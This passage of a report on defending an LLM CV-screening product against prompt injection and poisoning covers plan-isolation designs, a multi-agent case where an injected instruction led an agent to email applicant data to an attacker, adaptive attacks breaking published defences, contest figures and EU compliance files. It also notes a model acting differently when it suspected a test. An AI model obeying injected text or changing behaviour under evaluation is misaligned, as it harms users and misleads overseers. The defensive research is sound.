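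Most failures happened because the planner had to decide everything in advance. An ordinary agent can open a second file when the first shows that it is needed, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan provided for it. The planner also needs information about the form of each function's results, because it writes code to handle results it never receives. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the function descriptions, as CaMeL's developers had done. The rules also cause failures. For example, a rule against paying account numbers found in untrusted documents also stops a user from paying a genuine invoice.

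The CV-screening program should lose less than these figures suggest, because recruiters keep making the same few requests. The manufacturer can write and test plans for those itself and use the planner only for unusual requests.

### Improvements in 2026

Nikolaou and colleagues check a plan before any of it runs. Their system turns the plan into a diagram of all the paths the program could take, and a model checker, which is a tool that examines every path, looks for one that breaks a rule. A rule for email might be

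AG( send_email → recipient_trusted )

where AG means "always, on every path". If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path and the planner tries to repair the plan. This saves the manufacturer from discovering at the last step that a long task was forbidden. It also allows rules about a whole task, for instance that every incident report the program opens must eventually be closed. The diagram simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe plans, and CaMeL still has to check actual values while the program runs.

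Peters-Gill and colleagues found that prompt injection can succeed against a system of several agents even when CaMeL protects each agent separately. In one experiment, three agents worked on the request "Send a summary of all job applicant info to Julie on Slack". The applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their plans, but the coordinator's request to the third agent, which handled messages, contained the summary with the injection in it. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

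They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any system with at least two such agents and a function that returns untrusted data has some request for which that data reaches a planner. Their remedy resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another a message and a separate set of values, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on data from a function. The receiving planner sees the message but not the values. This lowered the share of maintenance tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models. Their software extends CaMeL's, so it still has the gap with the unlabelled values.

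*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes fixing in advance which functions and destinations each branch of a plan may use. If a decision depends on a critical value that only an untrusted source could supply, the program asks the user. An attacker can still push the program into a different branch, but that branch can use only the functions and destinations fixed for it.

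### The CV-screening program, redesigned

In the original design, one language model read the CVs, answered the recruiter and sent email. The manufacturer could divide that work as follows:

1. The planner receives the recruiter's request and a list of functions, but no CV text.
2. For each CV, the program starts a fresh reader that has no functions and no memory of other CVs. The reader gets only the text that a person would see on the page.
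3. The reader returns a short summary and a few values in a fixed form, such as years of experience and a yes or no for each licence the job requires.
4. Ordinary code compares candidates by these values. It displays the summaries as plain text without links or images, because loading an image from an outside address can itself send data there.
5. The email function accepts only an application number and the number of a ready-made message. It looks up the address on the application form, and the recruiter approves the message before it goes out.

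Suppose an applicant's order to send all the other candidates' details to an outside address gets past the visible-text check. The reader has no other candidate's details and no way to send them, so the most it can do to obey is write "details sent" in the summary. The worst the applicant can do with email is trigger an unnecessary request for a certificate, which goes to someone else if the applicant gave that person's address on the form.

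The division also helps against a poisoned model. A trigger phrase in a CV cannot activate a backdoor in the planner, because the planner never receives the phrase.

The applicant's own ranking is harder to protect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss almost the same product and conclude that separate readers stop a CV from discrediting other applicants, for example by telling the model to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. But a CV can still make its own reader report 20 years of experience instead of two. They note that an applicant could also get a better ranking by sending in a particularly good-looking CV. The difference is that a recruiter can question the applicant about a visible false claim, but not about a sentence that only the model has read.

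The manufacturer can narrow this gap by making the reader quote the line of the CV that supports each value. Ordinary code then checks that the line appears in the visible text, and the recruiter sees it next to the value. To claim 20 years, the applicant has to mention 20 years where people can read it. But the code can't judge whether the quoted line supports the value, and it can't check a flattering tone in the summary, because the tone doesn't come from any single line. If the recruiter relies on the summary, the "reject" from the separate classifier may have little influence on the decision.

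### Which claims can be proved

| Claim about the redesigned program | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| No text in a CV can add a step to the plan | Proof: the planner never receives CV text |
| Email goes only to the address on the applicant's form and contains only a ready-made message | Proof: the code of the email function allows nothing else |
| A CV cannot change another candidate's summary | Proof: each reader sees one CV and keeps no memory |
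| The planner's program does what the recruiter asked | Test |
| The summary gives a fair picture of the CV | Test |
| Hidden text does not improve the applicant's ranking | Test |
| Recruiters notice misleading summaries and unnecessary emails | Test with real recruiters |

A proof here is an argument based on the code that a reviewer can follow or a computer can check, so it can support the limit of 1 in 100,000 for leaked files. The proof does not rely on the recruiter's approval of each email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve things they shouldn't, so the email function has to be safe even if the recruiter clicks "yes" every time.

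The proof holds only if the list of exits is complete. Suppose the program sends crash reports to an outside company, and each report includes the contents of memory, such as the last ten CVs. An applicant whose CV makes the program crash could then cause a leak without using the email function. OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to look for such routes. A source is any place where an attacker can influence the system, and a sink is any function that could do harm in the wrong circumstances. The manufacturer lists both and checks every path between them, including those that don't involve AI.

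The claim also needs to be worded narrowly. OpenAI promises only that its protection for links will stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, and it warns that the page behind the link may still be misleading or harmful. The maker of the CV-screening program could similarly state that no text in a CV can make the program send another candidate's file to an outside address, which an inspector can check against the code. A claim that the program prevents prompt injection would be false if a hidden sentence in a CV even once made the program's summary more favourable.

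## What does passing a prompt-injection test prove?

The maker of the redesigned CV-screening program can prove from the code where the program sends email, but only a test can show how often hidden text improves an applicant's ranking or makes a summary too flattering. Passing such a test proves that the attacks the testers tried did not work. If those attacks were independent of each other and resembled what real attackers will do, the result also gives an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. Those conditions rarely hold, because real attackers learn from failures and keep the wording that works best. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence if the testers could adapt their attacks in the same way.

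### How a test is built

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which researchers used to measure CaMeL's drawbacks, is an example of such a test. It simulates four workplaces, each with user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The test pairs each task once with every goal in the same workplace.

| Workplace | User's tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
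|---|---|---|---|
| Office with email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack, a chat service for companies | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each case has three steps:

1. The test software puts the attacker's text where an outsider could have put it, such as in an incoming email or on a web page.
2. The agent receives the user's task and reads the planted text while working on it.
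3. Ordinary code inspects the simulated workplace afterwards, for instance to see whether money has left the account.

Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model to judge the outcome, because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge. They report how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly and without harmful side effects during an attack, and how often the attacker reaches the goal (the attack success rate). The attack success rate means little without the other two figures, since an agent that refuses every task would never follow an injected instruction.

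The tester also decides what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets, and both choices can change the success rate against the same agent. The standard attack text in AgentDojo addresses the model and its user by name. Against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correct names raised the success rate from 45.8 to 47.7 per cent, but one wrong name cut it to about 23 per cent. When the team tried four wordings and counted a case as broken if any of them worked, the rate rose by another 10 per cent.

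Researchers still use AgentDojo, which has grown to more than 900 cases according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) uses it alongside AgentDyn, a newer set with longer tasks in which some outside documents contain helpful instructions. AgentDyn is closer to what the CV-screening program faces, because honest CVs contain instructions too.

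### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating AgentDojo as a fixed test, because it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. One method was a search program that proposes an injection, observes how the system reacts and revises the text, up to 800 times per case.

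The table gives the results for seven of the defences, each tested with two models on 80 AgentDojo cases. "Fixed" is the success rate of one standard attack text, and "adaptive" is the share of cases in which the search program found at least one text that worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
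| Spotlighting (marks in the input) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, was 2 per cent, but the search program reached 96 per cent. Attacks on StruQ, another trained defence, succeeded in every case the team tried. Data Sentinel checks whether a document has distracted a model from a dummy task, yet attackers got the protected model to do their task instead of the user's with over 80 per cent accuracy. RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks,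 in which users themselves try to get harmful content out of a model. RPO failed in 98 per cent of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100 per cent.

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without any added defence, so every product in the table would have passed with a perfect score. That should worry anyone who relies on a fixed test. Still, at least one defence was partly effective. On Gemini, PIGuard lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 100 to 71 per cent, although the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74 to 39 per cent.

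A manufacturer could object that the attackers had unrealistic help. For the filters, the search program received the filter's confidence score after each try, and the team put no tight limit on computing power. An applicant gets no such feedback from an employer, but can practise at home on the same open-weight model or buy a licence for the CV-screening program and practise on that. On one open-weight model, the search program beat MELON in 76 per cent of cases without details of how MELON worked, and in 95 per cent with them. It also needed few tries. In the cases it won, the median number was between 13 and 46 for Gemini and between 38 and 110 for GPT-5 Mini.

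Human attackers did even better than the search program. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On 29 cases that both the participants and the program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. Yet most individual attempts failed, even against defences that were beaten. For example, about 0.2 per cent of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching.

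The team left out CaMeL and similar designs because the fixed plans in those designs would have defeated most of the attacks in the test. The results therefore don't count against the redesigned email function, but they cast doubt on any claim that a filter prevents prompt injection from corrupting the summaries.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which anyone can try to hijack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which participants attacked 22 models with direct and indirect injections. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies.

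*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later three-week contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user no hint of it. The participants did not know which model they were attacking.

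No model withstood every attack, but the size of the problem depends on how one counts:

| What the figure counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Attacks from a set of 2,679 proven ones that worked when repeated on this model | 2.5% | 45% |

The CV-screening manufacturer would also have to count attacks that the agent did not hide, because a leaked file is just as bad if the recruiter notices. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent hid its action, so its figures are too low for this harm. Dziemian and colleagues report that the more robust models carried out the harmful action in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts, whether or not they hid it.

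Other features of the contest made attacks easier than in real life. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. The team therefore regards its figures as an upper limit for attacks within a single turn of conversation, not a forecast. That seems right for an average attacker, but a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts on every model, so participants had evidently not run out of ideas when the contest closed.

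Attacks also carried over from one model to another. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. The CV-screening program uses an open-weight model, and open-weight models were generally among the less resistant. Its manufacturer should therefore test it with attacks that succeed against the most resistant models, not just those known to work on its own. Most of these attacks are not public, but the organisers offer to run the full set on request.

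### Figures in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of its tests of a new model. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI include success rates for prompt injections. The Claude figures in the table come from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Fable 5 and The Decoder for Opus 5. The GPT figures come from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German consultancy ctsd, and from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). A dash marks a rate given without a number of tries.

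| Model | Setting | Tries | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
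| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections | – | 2.87% |

Models have become harder to mislead. On Gray Swan's test with 15 tries, the attack success rate fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections.

The models can't be reliably ranked by this table, though, because the tests differ. Opus 5, for example, has a rate of 0 per cent in the browser, 2.0 per cent on Gray Swan's test and 4.8 per cent in a comparison with GPT-6 Astra reported by ctsd. The developers also choose the test environments for their own cards. As TechRepublic notes about an earlier OpenAI model, such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

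Google's models do less well in the outside figures, but those figures are older and cover models that Google has since replaced. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated their 2,679 proven attacks, 16 per cent worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

System cards go out of date within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has its own section on prompt injection, came out the same month (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A manufacturer that builds on one of these models should take its figures from the card for the exact version it uses. The CV-screening manufacturer cannot use any of these figures because it uses a different model.

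Another reason for caution is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice. Those audits were not injection tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the behaviour changes. But a model might well be warier of text in an obviously artificial CV, so testers should start from realistic ones.

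### What no success in 3,000 tries shows

Suppose testers hide text in 3,000 CVs and not one of them gets a better result than its original version. If every try has the same chance *p* of success, and no try affects another, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

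For 3,000 tries, the limit is about 0.1 per cent, which matches the rate of 1 in 1,000 per CV that the manufacturer set for wrong rankings. A product in which 0.1 per cent or more of injections succeed would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that a product that passes is safe with 95 per cent probability.

By the same formula, if the 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5 were independent tries, the absence of any successful attack would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3 per cent. To support a limit of 0.1 per cent, testers need more tries if any attack succeeds, about 4,750 with one success and 6,300 with two.

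An attack success rate of 0.1 per cent also looks less reassuring when attackers try repeatedly. The probability of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, this is 2 per cent for 20 tries and 63 per cent for 1,000. The manufacturer had chosen 2 per cent as its limit per attacker for wrong rankings.

A manufacturer that repeats the test until the product passes invalidates the calculation. A product with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tries without a failure. Over ten such runs, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one clean run. If the manufacturer files only that run, the result does not support 95 per cent confidence.

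Tries that resemble each other prove less than the same number of independent tries. Suppose the testers write 30 injections and put each into 100 CVs. If the CV hardly matters and each injection either works or doesn't, they have made 30 tries rather than 3,000, and the upper limit on the success rate is 9.5 per cent. This is plausible, because Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks, all variants of one template, that between them worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. AgentDojo has 629 cases but only 27 attacker goals, and a tester who uses one standard text for all of them has tested only one wording.

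### Why the limit fails against an attacker who learns

The upper limit applies to the average success rate of the attacks in the test, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 works every time and the others never do. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen wordings would have a 74 per cent chance of missing it, in which case the manufacturer would report a success rate below 0.1 per cent. An applicant who found that wording after a week of practice at home would still succeed with the first CV they submitted.

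Nasr and colleagues' results show the same pattern. The standard attack on GPT-5 Mini without an added defence failed in all 80 cases, so the formula gives an upper limit of 3.7 per cent on its success rate. The search program then succeeded in 75 per cent of the same cases. The limit was calculated correctly, but it applies only to attackers who send one standard text and give up.

When the manufacturer worked out its limit of 1 in 1,000 per CV, it assumed the limit would hold for every CV an attacker might send, whatever the attacker had learned. A random sample of attacks supports the limit only for applicants who choose their injections much as the testers did, for instance by copying them from the internet. Many applicants probably do that, so the figure is still useful for estimating how often crude attacks will work.

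A prompt-injection test measures resistance only to the kinds of attack it includes. Testing with English sentences doesn't show how the system handles an instruction in a picture or an unusual encoding, and a test run in 2027 can't include a technique invented in 2028. Running more attempts of the same kind only makes the estimate for that kind more precise.

The formula for repeated tries can also overestimate how often attacks succeed. At 17.8 per cent per try, at least one of 200 independent tries against Claude Opus 4.6 would almost certainly succeed, but the actual figure was 78.6 per cent. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others very hard. If a fifth of scenarios always broke and the rest never did, the success rate would be 20 per cent after either one try or 200. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of repeated tries directly instead of calculating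 it from the single-try rate.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust" and that a good evaluation tries hard to break the defence and fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that in alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour by the model itself, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A successful attack is much more conclusive, because a single one proves that the product can fail.

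### Testers who adapt, within a stated budget

A better test measures success per attacker rather than per text. The manufacturer recruits testers, tells them how the defences work, gives each a copy of the program to practise on, and then lets each send 20 CVs to the version under test. A tester counts as successful if any of the 20 gets the wrong result. This matches the manufacturer's limits, which are also set per attacker.

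It also shows how many testers the manufacturer would need. The formula is the same, with testers in place of CVs:

| Testers, none of whom succeeds | 95% upper limit on the share of such attackers who would succeed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 464 | 0.6% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A team of five consultants, which is what a small company would normally hire, can support almost no numerical claim. It can find weaknesses, and the manufacturer should hire it for that. To support the limit of 2 per cent for wrong rankings, the manufacturer would need 149 testers whose attacks all fail. A public contest could provide that many, since the one that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had 464 participants for a prize pool of $40,000. No test of this kind can support the limit of 1 in 100,000 for leaked files.

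Even 149 failed attacks would not prove that prompt injection is prevented. Most contest participants are less skilled than the best attackers, though they may well be more skilled than the average job applicant. Attackers also share what they find. Once someone posts a working text, the next hundred applicants can use it without any skill, so their chances of success are no longer independent.

The budget means little unless it includes practice. Nasr and colleagues found that their search program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, so a test that allows ten would miss most of what the program can do. A test can realistically limit the number of CVs an attacker submits, because an employer would notice 800 applications from one person, but not the number of practice attempts the attacker makes at home.

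Outside testers are preferable to the manufacturer's own engineers, who tend to test for what they built the filter to catch. Outsiders have interests too, since AI companies sponsor Gray Swan's contests and publish the results in their system cards. A manufacturer's file should therefore name who paid for the testing. Automated attacks are a useful supplement because they are easy to repeat, but the contest run by Nasr and colleagues suggests that they cannot yet replace human testers.

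### Testing the whole product, more than once

Testing a model alone reveals little about the security of a product that contains it. Opus 4.6, for example, resisted every attack in one setting but often failed in another. The CV-screening program adds its own instructions to the model, along with a PDF-to-text converter, filters, and code that restricts the email function. The restrictions may make a successful injection harmless, while a poorly designed converter may pass the model white text that no recruiter can see. Only a test of the program as customers install it covers both effects.

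Gray Swan has begun to test this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public competition with large prizes for indirect injections against agent software that companies already use in production. The report also lists six rounds of Gray Swan's injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, with more to come. Repeating the tests often makes sense because both the models and the attacks change. When a manufacturer switches to a newer language model or rewrites the model's standing instructions, the resulting product is untested.

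Old attacks remain useful for such repeat tests. The manufacturer can run every injection that has ever worked against the new version within hours, and any success shows that the update has reopened a vulnerability. It should run each injection several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. But passing these tests shows only that old vulnerabilities are still closed, and a defence trained on those attacks will pass almost automatically.

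It is harder to judge whether an attack has succeeded when the target is a summary than when it is a leak. Code can check whether an email left the program, but someone has to decide whether a summary is too kind. A language model can do this for thousands of CVs, but an injection can mislead it too. Nasr and colleagues saw automated attackers earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. The manufacturer could use a model to compare each summary with that of the unaltered CV, then have people check every reported successful attack and a random sample of the reported failed ones.

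### What an acceptance criterion has to state

A fair criterion is one that a good product can meet and a bad one cannot meet by luck. No product that lets a language model read strangers' text could meet the criterion "No injection ever works". A bad product could meet "The product passes AgentDojo" by luck, as the zeros for GPT-5 Mini show. The draft standard prEN 18282 probably sets no general number, so the manufacturer will have to write its own criterion. The table gives an invented example of a criterion for wrong rankings.

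| What to state | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | A CV that the program would otherwise reject leads to an invitation because of hidden text | Testers count odd replies, or only blocked inputs |
| The product | The release version with both models, all filters and the PDF converter | The result describes the bare model |
| The attacker's knowledge | Full description of the defences, a copy of the language model, a licence for the program | The defence works only while it is secret |
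| The budget | Two weeks of practice, then 20 CVs per tester | Testers stop before the attack starts to work |
| The testers | Outsiders, with prizes for success | The engineers test what they expected |
| The rule for counting | A tester succeeds if any of the 20 CVs does | A low rate per try hides the fact that most attackers win |
| The limit | At most 2 per cent of attackers, with 95 per cent confidence, so 149 testers and no success | Nobody can tell whether the test was large enough |
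| The end of the test | Fixed in advance, with every run on file | The manufacturer repeats the test until it passes |
| Usefulness | At least 95 per cent of honest CVs get a correct summary without a false alarm | A program that blocks everything passes |
| Expiry | Six months, or the next change to a model, filter or instruction | An old result covers a new product |

The manufacturer has to write all this down before the test, because Article 9 of the AI Act requires thresholds to be defined in advance. If a tester succeeds, the manufacturer should fix the weakness and repeat the test with new testers. Rerunning only the successful attack would show only that this exact text no longer works, and a slightly reworded version might still work.

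If the system passes, the manufacturer could claim that none of 149 informed outsiders, with two weeks of practice and 20 CVs each, obtained an invitation through hidden text in the version tested. An inspector can check that claim and dispute whether two weeks was enough. The shorter claim that attacks succeed less than 2 per cent of the time omits which attackers the figure applies to.

The criterion for leaked files is simpler because the claim rests on the code, not on a success rate. The testers look for any exit missing from the manufacturer's list, and a single leak refutes the proof, however many tries it took.

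## What goes into the evidence file, and who checks it?

Article 31 of the CRA requires a single set of technical documentation for a product that also falls under the AI Act, so the maker of the CV-screening program has to combine its proofs, test results and supplier records in one file. It must finish the file before the first sale and update it at least until the support period ends. Nobody outside the company has to read this file before the sale, but an authority can demand it at any time afterwards.

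### The required contents

Annex VII of the CRA (in the European Union's 2024 text) and Annex IV of the AI Act each list what the file must contain. The table shows the entries relevant to poisoning and injection. The AI Act column follows the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, which predates the July 2026 amendments.

| Subject | CRA, Annex VII | AI Act, Annex IV | Possible entry for the CV-screening program |
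|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cybersecurity risk assessment | Description of the risk-management system | Limits of 2 per cent for wrong rankings and 1 in 100,000 for leaks, with reasons |
| Training data | No entry | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Employer and date for each of the 100,000 applications |
| Other companies' models | Software bill of materials | How the provider used or modified them | Name, version and hash of the language model |
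| Design | Architecture | Architecture, key choices and trade-offs | Why the classifier consists of 250 models, although one would be more accurate |
| Security | The manufacturer's own solutions, where it has not applied official standards | "Cybersecurity measures put in place" | Separate readers, ready-made emails, list of exits |
| Tests | Test reports | Methods, metrics, logs, and reports with a date and signature | The contest with 149 testers, including any failed runs |
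| Changes | Software versions that affect compliance | Past changes, and those planned in advance | Retraining of the classifier twice a year |

The AI Act's entry on security is only five words long, but a list of filters is not enough to fill it, because Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance and to give authorities the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form". The entry on trade-offs is also useful, because the manufacturer has to explain there why it split the training data into 250 parts and not 50.

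The file must also list the harmonised standards the manufacturer applied. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* is still a draft, so it belongs under "other" technical specifications, and the manufacturer must describe its own solutions in detail.

Both laws let smaller companies use a simplified form, but they set different size limits. The AI Act, as amended in July 2026, offers the form to small and medium-sized companies and to small mid-caps. The CRA offers its form only to micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 employees. A manufacturer with 150 employees could therefore simplify the AI Act part of its single file but not the CRA part. Under both laws, a company that uses the simplified form must still demonstrate the same level of security.

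### The instructions for use

Some of the evidence also goes to customers. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested the system against and that customers can expect. They must also mention known circumstances that could affect that level. Annex II of the CRA adds the product's security properties, foreseeable misuse that could create significant risks, the date on which support ends, and a contact for reporting vulnerabilities.

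The statement "Protected against prompt injection" would not meet the duty in Article 13, because it doesn't give a level of protection. The manufacturer could instead write something like this example, in which the results are made up for illustration: "In October 2027, 149 outside testers practised for two weeks and then each sent 20 CVs to version 1.0. None got an invitation through hidden text. Visible text can still make a summary too favourable, so read the CV before you decide."

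Such a statement reveals little that would help attackers in this case, because the testers knew how the defences worked and the result does not depend on secrecy.

### Who reads the file

Under internal control, only the manufacturer checks the evidence file before the product is sold. Annex VI of the AI Act, which applies to the CV-screening program, requires the provider to verify its quality-management system, examine the technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verify that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. The annex does not require different people to write and check the file, but a careful company would have it checked by someone who did not build the defences and who has the power to stop the release.

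Notified bodies read the file only for certain products. Among the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, they currently do so only for biometric systems, such as face recognition, according to the preamble to the EU's amending law. They also examine many medical devices that contain AI and some products that the CRA classes as important or critical.

In the CRA's type examination, the notified body studies the documentation and examines samples of critical parts of the product. If the manufacturer has not followed a harmonised standard, the body must test, or have someone else test, whether the manufacturer's own solutions meet the requirements. It then issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one. After that, it must follow the state of the art and decide whether new developments mean the product needs another look. For AI in products such as medical devices, Annex VII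 of the AI Act also gives the notified body access to the training data and, if no other means is sufficient, to the trained model. As a test, an assessor with that access could add poisoned examples to a copy of the data and retrain the model.

Market surveillance authorities can check the file after the product is sold. Under Article 52 of the CRA, the authority responsible for the AI Act also enforces the CRA for high-risk AI systems, so the manufacturer answers to one authority under both laws. On a reasoned request, the manufacturer must provide everything needed to demonstrate conformity, including internal design and development documents. Article 74 of the AI Act also gives the authority access to the training data. The authority can ask ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for technical advice. Data protection authorities can request the file too, and could realistically do so for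 a program that reads CVs.

Since July 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has replaced the national authority as supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. For example, it would supervise a recruitment tool sold by the company that made the tool's language model. The CV-screening program remains with the national authority because its language model comes from another company.

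A complete file does not fully protect the manufacturer. Article 57 of the CRA covers products that comply with the act but still present a significant cybersecurity risk along with another risk, such as one to people's health or to compliance with fundamental-rights law. The authority must then require the manufacturer to act, and can have the product withdrawn.

### How ready the assessors are

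Little public evidence exists on how well these bodies can judge machine learning, and most of it is discouraging. ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023) reports a survey of national authorities that found low readiness to make companies address AI cybersecurity. ENISA recommended supplementing ordinary security work with AI-specific practices, such as repeated, measurable assessments of poisoning risk.

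The survey is older than the AI Act, and authorities have had three years to improve, but later documents mainly report delays. The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus mentions delays in designating national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity, as does the preamble to the final law. Neither document measures anyone's skill, and a country could designate an authority on time without hiring anyone who can tell a fixed attack from an adaptive one.

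The CRA does call for staff with the necessary cybersecurity skills, and Article 70 of the AI Act calls for permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. The amending law also introduces codes for the types of AI system that each notified body may assess, including codes for the underlying technology, so a body that knows only image classifiers should not end up assessing language models. Bodies approved under other product laws, such as those for medical devices, may assess AI in those products for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. For the CRA, member states must "strive to ensure" that there are enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before the main duties apply.

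Spain has given manufacturers more guidance. AESIA, the agency that supervises AI there, has published a cybersecurity guide that came out of its sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop systems under an authority's supervision. The guide is not binding, and the agency planned to update it once the Omnibus had passed. A separate AESIA guide explains what the technical documentation must contain and how to keep it. A Spanish inspector may well start from these guides, so a manufacturer that sells in Spain should read them.

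Elsewhere, it is safest to assume that the file's reader is intelligent but has never trained a model. That reader needs the evidence and an explanation of why it is sufficient.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a product has a certain property. Engineers have long used such cases to argue that railways and nuclear plants are safe. For a leak from the CV-screening program, the case could look like this:

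1. The claim: no text in a CV can make the program send another candidate's file to an outside address.
2. The argument: data can leave the program only through the exits on a list, and each exit blocks other candidates' files whatever the CV contains.
3. The evidence: the list of exits, a review of the code behind each one, and network rules that block every other connection.
4. The doubts: the reviewers may have missed a bug, and somebody may have set up the network rules wrongly.

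Technical files often leave out the argument linking the evidence to the conclusion. An inspector then has a code review and a list of exits, and must guess why the two together should be enough. If the file includes the argument, the inspector can question each step, for instance by asking who compiled the list.

*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to Article 15(5). It identifies 23 duties in the AI Act that relate to security, safety or robustness, 15 of them for providers of high-risk systems. Many of these duties depend on words such as "appropriate" or "suitable". Without technical standards to define those words, a provider has to choose a strategy and justify it, and an assurance case is a natural format for that. The paper presents its argument in Goal Structuring Notation,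 a diagram format with separate boxes for goals, strategies, justifications, context, evidence and counterclaims.

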